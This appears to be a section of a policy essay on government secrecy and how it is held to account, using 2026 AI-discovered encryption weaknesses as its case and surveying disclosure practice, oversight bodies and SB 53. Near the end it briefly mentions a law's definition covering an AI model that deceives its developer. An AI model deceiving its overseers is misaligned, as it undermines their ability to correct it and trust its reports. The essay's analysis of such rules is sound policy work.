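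These clues are weak, because everyone involved has other motives. AI companies benefit from seeming both powerful and responsible. Several of the security firms that praised the warning sell help with migration. The NSA is in the most awkward position, because it also breaks codes. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led many cryptographers to conclude that the agency had planted a weakness in a NIST-approved method for generating random numbers. NIST withdrew the method the following year. People who remember this might distrust the NSA's advice now, but researchers from many countries designed and attacked the post-quantum standards in an open competition, so nobody has to trust the agency alone. The NSA also gives up some of its own chances to exploit weak encryption when it tells the world to abandon it, except on traffic it has already stored.

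The agency has caused this kind of guessing before. In August 2015 it suddenly announced plans to move to post-quantum methods, and told users who had not yet switched to the elliptic-curve encryption it had been promoting not to spend much on switching. It explained little. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes collected the theories that followed, including a secret break of elliptic curves and a secret quantum computer. No public evidence has since confirmed either.

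### Earlier secrets about codes

A company and the NSA have kept a codebreaking discovery to themselves at least once before. In 1974 IBM researchers were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks later used around the world, when they found a powerful new technique for attacking such ciphers. The NSA already knew of it and asked them to keep it secret. IBM made the cipher resistant to the technique without saying why. Two Israeli researchers rediscovered and published the attack around 1990, and one of the IBM designers, Don Coppersmith, confirmed the story in 1994.

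Secrecy worked in one respect, since users were protected from an attack they had never heard of. But many outsiders suspected during those years that the NSA had sabotaged the unexplained parts of the design. They had better grounds for objecting to the cipher's short key, which the agency had favoured and which eventually made it breakable by brute force.

A few years later the government tried to restrict what private inventors could say. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must send an application to defence agencies if publishing it might harm national security. If an agency asks for secrecy, the office can order the inventor not to disclose the invention, even if the government had no part in it. Orders last for up to a year, and officials can renew them. Inventors can claim compensation, but those who disobey may face prison. More than 5,000 orders were in force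 in the early 2020s, many of them on work that the government had paid for.

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device, and a group of private inventors in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler they had designed. Both went to the press, and the government lifted Davida's order in June and the other in October. That May, the Justice Department had advised that using export rules to control scientists' ideas about cryptography would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Warren faced the same issue a year later in the Progressive case.

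The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for an agreement. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them, and that they be free to decline its requests. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent their papers, and the agency asked for few changes. Other agencies still made mistakes. In 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, put a secrecy order on a method that three Israeli scientists had already described in lectures abroad. Officials soon withdrew the order, reportedly after the NSA stepped in.

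In the 1970s the government worried that the public would get encryption too strong for it to break. By 2026 the worry was that the public's encryption was too weak, and officials and researchers had less to disagree about because both wanted to strengthen it. The Invention Secrecy Act was also of little use, because it applies to patent applications and a company has no obvious reason to patent a mathematical weakness. In both periods authors consulted the NSA voluntarily, but the 1980s review assumed that a paper would be published, and the 2026 consultation did not.

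### When nobody can issue a patch

Software researchers customarily tell the maker about a flaw before they tell the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give the maker 90 days to fix it. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and publication lets others check the repair and learn from the mistake.

Dan Kaminsky's experience in 2008 shows how hard it is to warn people about a flaw without revealing its details. He had found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software makers met in secret and released repairs together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it at a conference in August, so that network operators would have a month to install the repairs. Within two weeks, one expert guessed the main idea in public, a security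 firm accidentally posted confirmation, and working attack code followed. The repairs had provided clues. The 13 days between their release and the leak still helped operators who installed them quickly.

No single company makes the encryption affected by the 2026 discoveries, and replacing it across the internet takes years. Publishing after 90 days would expose almost everyone, but waiting until all users are safe could keep the findings secret indefinitely. On 5 December, the companies did not say when they would publish. They could publish in stages, for example by naming the affected methods first and releasing the mathematics later, or they could let a panel like the one that reviewed the lattice papers recommend a date.

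### How agencies decide whether to reveal a flaw

When an American agency itself finds a flaw that isn't public, officials are supposed to use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose it. The process dates from around 2010, and the White House published its current charter in November 2017. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs other interested agencies. If they disagree about what to do, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. A dissenting agency can appeal to the National Security Council. Every year, the board must review any flaws it has decided to keep secret.

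Under the charter, members should weigh the defensive concerns against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations. The defensive concerns are how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do, and whether users would install a fix. Members should also consider how American companies and foreign relations would be affected if people found out that the government had known about the flaw.

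These are sensible questions, but the process has gaps. Agreements with private suppliers or foreign partners can limit what the government discloses. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the locked iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting, then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. The process is set by policy rather than statute, so a President can change it. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws to the products' makers in 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years. The government does not publish how many flaws it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell what share it disclosed.

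It is unclear whether officials used this process for the encryption discoveries. The process suits weaknesses that an agency finds and the product's maker can repair. Companies made these discoveries and reported them to the government, so officials could not have kept them secret on their own. The remaining questions were how much to disclose and when, and the charter gives little guidance for a repair that takes years. The clearinghouse for software flaws that the June 2026 order created would face the same difficulty.

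### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The worst known outcome of withholding a flaw began with a theft from the NSA. The agency had found a weakness in the way Windows computers share files and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the NSA used the tool for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence from it. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA material. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

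On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used the tool to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. A second program, NotPetya, used the same tool in June and did more financial damage.

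The hospitals shared the blame with the NSA, because they had not installed a patch that had been available for two months. But if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far more computers would have been safe by 2017. The agency may have estimated the flaw's value correctly, but it misjudged its ability to keep control of the tool.

The same question now applies to Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that both companies stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and only the higher levels are meant to stop capable states. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it. The report concerned the theft of models rather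 than notes on the weaknesses, but a thief with the right model might be able to find the weaknesses again. On 5 December, the companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

If the discoveries leaked, defenders would be worse off than in 2017, when most Windows users only had to install one free update. In December 2026, the NSA was still asking the operators of America's most sensitive networks to list where they used the older encryption.

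## How secret decisions are held to account

Some government policies would fail if officials announced them in advance, but citizens cannot judge a policy they cannot see. The political theorist Dennis Thompson addressed this conflict in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), arguing that the decision to keep a secret can itself be public. Citizens can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars, for example, without knowing where the cars are.

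Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already turned the idea into a test, which Sagar (2007) describes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. A government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens should be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards. The US government's classified test of AI hacking abilities meets part of this standard, because a published order announced it. The framework for reviewing AI models does worse, because its unpublished rules are the policy itself. Germany's intelligence assessment of the origin of COVID-19 failed completely, because the public did not know it existed until March 2025.

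*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes Thompson's remark that citizens might well consent to some secret policies "if they had the opportunity". An official could take that as permission to skip public debate. Sagar, citing Thompson's earlier work, objects that officials convinced they are right will almost always believe citizens would agree with them. The Blog of the APA (2026) adds that even necessary secrecy excludes people from decisions they are supposed to share in.

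### Deep and shallow secrets

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the law professor David Pozen calls a government secret deep when a small group of similar officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and shallow when the public knows that something is missing but not what. Most secrets fall between the two, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. The Nevada germ factory was a deep secret until journalists revealed it in 2001. The encryption weaknesses became a shallow secret on 2 December 2026.

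Most legal remedies need someone to start them, so a secret is harder to challenge when outsiders don't know it exists. A FOIA request has to describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows there is something to sue about. Pozen warns that freedom of information laws may even push officials towards this deeper kind of secrecy to avoid requests.

He proposes that Congress require what he calls second-order disclosure, in which the government would publish the types of secret activity it undertakes, the reasons, the procedure and the legal authority, but withhold the specifics. If it could not tell the public even that much, it should tell Congress. Failing that, it should consult other agencies or, as a last resort, more people within the same agency. A more ambitious version would copy Sweden, where departments keep a public register of their documents, including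 ones they may refuse to release.

Sagar doubts that any of this can work without the goodwill of the officials concerned. Sometimes the existence of a secret is itself sensitive, and the executive decides when that is so. His example is the American intelligence budget. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had told Congress that publishing a single total would soon lead to a debate about what it included, and then to details of operations. The budget stayed secret for decades. In October 2007, under a new law, the government published a total of $43.5 billion, and it has released the figure every year since. A detailed version became public in 2013, but through Edward Snowden's leak rather than the debate Colby had feared. Officials seem to have overestimated the harm of disclosure.

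### Whether oversight weakens a country

*A Boom with Review* (Colaresi 2012) used data on international disputes to test whether oversight makes democracies worse at protecting themselves, which would be a strong argument for having less of it. It compared democracies that had effective oversight of national security with those that lacked it, looking at freedom of information laws that cover security, the investigative powers of legislatures, and press freedom.

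He used a Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank sports teams. Each country has an ability score a, and the chance that country i beats country j is

P = a_i ÷ (a_i + a_j)

A country with a score of 3 would beat one with a score of 2 in 60% of disputes. Colaresi then examined which national characteristics go with higher scores, and found that oversight raised a democracy's chance of winning and the number of casualties it was expected to inflict on its enemy. Democracies did best when they had both competitive elections and institutions that later revealed classified information.

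His explanation is that people will support a government that keeps secrets now if they expect to learn the truth later. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) pointed out that no one had yet tested whether such democracies can keep more secrets in the short run. Countries with good oversight may also be better governed in other ways, which could explain the result. Winning a dispute is also a poor proxy for avoiding an accident with a new technology, where learning the truth afterwards may be too late. His study is good evidence against the claim that oversight generally weakens a state, but it offers little guidance on how to oversee a decision that officials must make this month.

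### How much the government overclassifies

In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that the American government classified far too much. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public cannot see, and recommended that Congress set the principles of classification by statute. The commission could not say how much classification was unnecessary. It cited a former National Security Council official who thought only about 10% protected legitimate secrets, but it also cited a 1995 finding by the Defense Department's inspector general that the department's classification process was fundamentally sound.

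Later official counts measure only how much agencies classify. They reported 23.4 million classification decisions in fiscal year 2008, according to Pozen, and about 49 million in 2017. Much of the increase came about because agencies began counting emails and other electronic documents more fully in 2009. National Intelligence University (2023) puts the cost of the system at $8.65 billion in 2007 and $18.39 billion in 2017, the last year with an official figure. These costs include guards and secure computers that even a well-run system would need. Sagar argues that a large number of secrets does not show that they are unjustified.

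Appeals provide more direct evidence. Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified record for release and, if it refuses, appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. Since 1996, the panel has released at least some material from roughly three-quarters of the records it has decided on. People appeal when they suspect the agency is wrong, so the rate for all secrets is surely lower. The Justice Department's inspector general examined a small sample of the department's classified documents in 2013 and found no sign of widespread misclassification, though many staff misunderstood the rules. The evidence suggests that officials often keep secrets longer and more broadly than necessary, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often.

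### Briefing Congress

Members of Congress may see classified information without a security clearance because voters elected them, but their staff must be cleared. The law requires the President to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but he can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders.

Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants. Officials had told a few members, including Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat. In July 2003 he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. Most members would also be unable to evaluate a briefing on a new virus or AI model without such help.

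Congress can investigate thoroughly when it has staff, documents and time. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent more than five years examining the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, and in December 2014 it published a summary of about 500 pages. The full report, more than ten times as long, stayed classified.

The AI briefings of April 2026 were much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI held separate classified sessions for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, not its members, according to Anews, citing Axios. They discussed their new models, the danger to critical infrastructure and a White House claim that China was copying American AI on an industrial scale. At another briefing that month, members saw what models could do with their safeguards disabled. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary".

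These sessions gave Congress early warning, but the companies were describing their own products, and the report mentions no independent expert who could question them. Congress had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

Senators later asked for something closer to Pozen's second-order disclosure. In an August 2026 letter, they asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, which would let companies and the public see the standards while Congress saw the sensitive evidence.

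### Inspectors general

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates waste and wrongdoing inside the agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can read classified files, so they are one of the few checks on secrets that nobody outside the agency knows about.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A secret court had approved all four applications after hearing only the government's side. Horowitz found the errors because his staff could compare the applications with the FBI's files.

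That investigation took more than a year and a half, long enough for a new AI model to become obsolete. Inspectors general also lack broad authority over private companies. An inspector general could examine how the NSA handled the encryption discoveries of December 2026, but not how Anthropic or OpenAI did. Their independence is also fragile. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but refused to reinstate those who had sued.

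### Courts

Since 1974, judges in FOIA cases have been able to read a classified record in private and decide for themselves whether it meets the conditions for secrecy. They rarely use this power against the government. Sagar cites a study from the early 1990s which found that judges had upheld the government's refusal to release records in nearly all of the hundreds of cases they had decided involving classified information. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington said it had "found it unwise to undertake searching judicial review" of official predictions of harm. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, worries that shallow secrets can conceal illegal government conduct.

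Judges have reason to defer to an agency's claim that a document must stay secret, because the agency may know how a foreign spy could combine it with other documents the judge hasn't seen. But deference also protects weak claims. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died in it, and the justices didn't read the report first. When the report became public decades later, it appeared to contain no details of the secret equipment on board, but it did describe failures in maintenance.

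Courts sometimes order disclosure. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York made the government release most of a legal memorandum on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen. The court reasoned that officials had already made the legal argument in public. The memorandum came out almost three years after a drone killed al-Awlaki. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes that the government should keep no secrets about the scope of its secret law, a principle that would have made part of the lawsuit unnecessary.

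Pozen suggests that judges should defer more to a secrecy decision if several agencies have reviewed the reasons for it. This would suit technical subjects because the judge would not have to settle a scientific dispute. It would also reward agencies for consulting others before withholding information.

### Outside scientists with clearances

Governments can also give independent scientists security clearances and ask them to check secret work. JASON, a group of mostly American academics, has done such reviews since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed research by the weapons laboratories on how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons last. The laboratories had concluded that most types would last at least 100 years, roughly twice as long as planners had previously assumed, and JASON agreed. The government published an unclassified summary, so Congress could use the conclusion when deciding whether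 to fund a new plutonium factory.

Expert review is the best of these mechanisms for technical risks that develop quickly. The cryptographers who examined Anthropic's lattice papers in November 2026 produced a useful assessment in two weeks and did not need clearances. For classified findings, the government would need a standing panel of experts who already have clearances, because a new clearance often takes months.

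The weakness of review by outside advisers is that they depend on the agency they review. A sponsor usually chooses what JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studies and decides how much of the answer to publish. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with the group, which survived because another agency took over as sponsor. The government can also withdraw advisers' security clearances. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

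### Declassification bodies

The interagency panel that hears appeals can overrule the agency that classified a record, which the Public Interest Declassification Board cannot.

Congress has created a stronger body at least once. A 1992 law set up a board of five private citizens with clearances to review records on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. The board could order agencies to release records unless the President overruled it, and it had made a very large collection public by the time it closed in 1998. Its members did not depend on the agencies for their next assignment, and the law required them to presume that records should be released.

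That board examined events that were three decades old. A similar body for new technology could review a decision after a fixed period, such as six months, and publish whatever no longer needed protection. Sagar objects to later review because officials can always claim the information is still dangerous, and a new administration may release only what embarrasses the old one. A board with staggered terms and the power to order release would answer much of this objection.

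### Whistleblowers and leaks

Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee or contractor can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In August 2019 a CIA officer used this procedure to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed, and the text became public 45 days after the officer filed it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

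Forty-five days is quick for government oversight. But the procedure worked because the inspector general turned a deep secret into a shallow one, and he lost his job. The procedure is also limited to intelligence work, so it would not usually protect an AI company's employee who knew that a model was dangerous.

Leaks are faster still. Sagar calls them "circumvention", because a leaker does not need the executive's cooperation. He notes that newspapers revealed the warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's secret prisons. But he finds no way to make leaking legitimate. If the law let officials release whatever they thought the public should know, the government could not keep even justified secrets. Readers also cannot check an anonymous source, who may have private motives. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, *The New York Times* reporter Judith Miller published false accounts of Iraqi weapons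 using anonymous sources. Other journalists later exposed the problem, so Sagar puts some hope in competition between news organisations.

Leaks are riskier when the secret is technical. A whistleblower can describe an unlawful wiretap programme without helping anyone repeat it, but one who leaks a file on a virus or an encryption flaw as evidence of misconduct may also reveal how to make the virus or exploit the flaw, and may not know enough to remove those details. In such cases, it is better to report the misconduct confidentially to someone with technical knowledge, provided that the report leads to action.

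### What is proposed or enacted for AI

Several recent measures are meant to make decisions about AI easier to check. Some would inform the public, while others would inform only another official.

On 9 September 2026 a coalition of 28 organisations, including groups from the left and right, asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing AI models (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*). The coalition wrote that the framework "must be public" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) and that the government has "a fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of the process (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of their private previews of the framework. This weakens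 the case for withholding it, because the people excluded include those who would have to plan around it. The government nevertheless refused a FOIA request for the text in October.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres act as outside assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

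The centres it names, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure buildings, skilled staff and contracts with the Pentagon, so they could start fairly soon. They rely on money from the government rather than from AI companies, but the NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Such a centre might catch technical mistakes but would be in a poor position to criticise the NSA's choices. The proposal would be stronger if an assessor could report disagreements to Congress.

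Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would bar companies from punishing workers who report AI dangers or violations of law to federal officials, Congress or their own managers, and it would override contracts that prohibit such reports. A worker who was punished could complain to the Labor Department and later sue. The bill went to committee, and the Senate had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

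Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those earning over $500 million a year have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They may remove trade secrets or security information from what they publish, but must say in general terms what they removed and why.

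Incident reporting under SB 53 works in stages:

1. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" reports it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
2. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, though the office may share it with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.
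3. Every year, starting in 2027, the office publishes a summary that combines the incidents and does not identify the companies.

Large developers must also regularly send the office confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. The law protects employees responsible for managing serious risks who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues.

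| Measure | What becomes public | What stays secret | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release sought by Americans for Responsible Innovation and others | The framework's text | The classified test and its threshold | Developers, journalists and Congress |
| Plan from the Federation of American Scientists | Criteria for trusted partners | The test and the assessors' detailed findings | Government-funded research centres |
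| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nothing automatically | The report, unless its recipient publishes it | Federal officials and Congress |
| SB 53 | Company frameworks and yearly incident summaries | Individual incident reports | California's emergency office and attorney general |

SB 53's arrangement resembles Thompson's answer, because the public knows what companies must report and will later see a summary. Confidentiality should also make companies more frank. But there are so few large developers that a summary may have to be vague to avoid identifying one. An emergency office is also unlikely to have the staff to check a company's account of an incident.

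SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. The definition covers catastrophic harm, certain deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The encryption discoveries of December 2026 do not obviously fit, since researchers were testing the models and nobody had been hurt. A developer could therefore comply with the law without filing an incident report about a discovery that affects much of the internet.

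### The case for tight secrecy

Defenders of tight secrecy reply that most of these mechanisms are too slow, that each new overseer may leak, and that rivals read whatever a democracy publishes. There is also some evidence that the public minds secrecy less than theorists do. Myrick ran three survey experiments on covert action, in which Americans judged cases with the same circumstances and outcomes that differed only in whether the government had kept its involvement secret. Respondents modestly preferred openness but cared more about results. With a technical risk, though, citizens may not learn the result until it is too late to change the policy.

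The objection that review is too slow is strong against courts and inspectors general, because they generally examine decisions after officials have made them. It is weaker against a standing panel of experts with security clearances, which could work alongside the officials. Officials may need to act before any review in an emergency, but that is no reason to skip a review a month later.

The danger of leaks depends on how many people already know. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks is

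1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a secret held by ten people, this chance is about 1%, and adding 20 overseers raises it to 3%. For a secret held by 1,000 people, it is 63%, and adding 20 overseers raises it to 64%. The defenders therefore have a point about the smallest secrets, but most government programmes involve far more than ten people. Mistakes in the smallest secrets are also the least likely to be caught by chance, so a few well-chosen overseers may be worth the extra risk.

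War on the Rocks argues, by contrast, that publicity can damage both intelligence and diplomacy. Leaders who expect an intelligence estimate to feature in public debate have a reason to pressure the analysts. Secrecy can also help arms control, because states are more willing to accept limits if doing so will not expose their weaknesses. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because he feared for his security.

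These are good reasons to keep raw intelligence and inspection results confidential while a decision is pending, but much weaker reasons to hide the procedure and legal authority behind a decision, because a foreign laboratory would gain almost nothing from knowing them.
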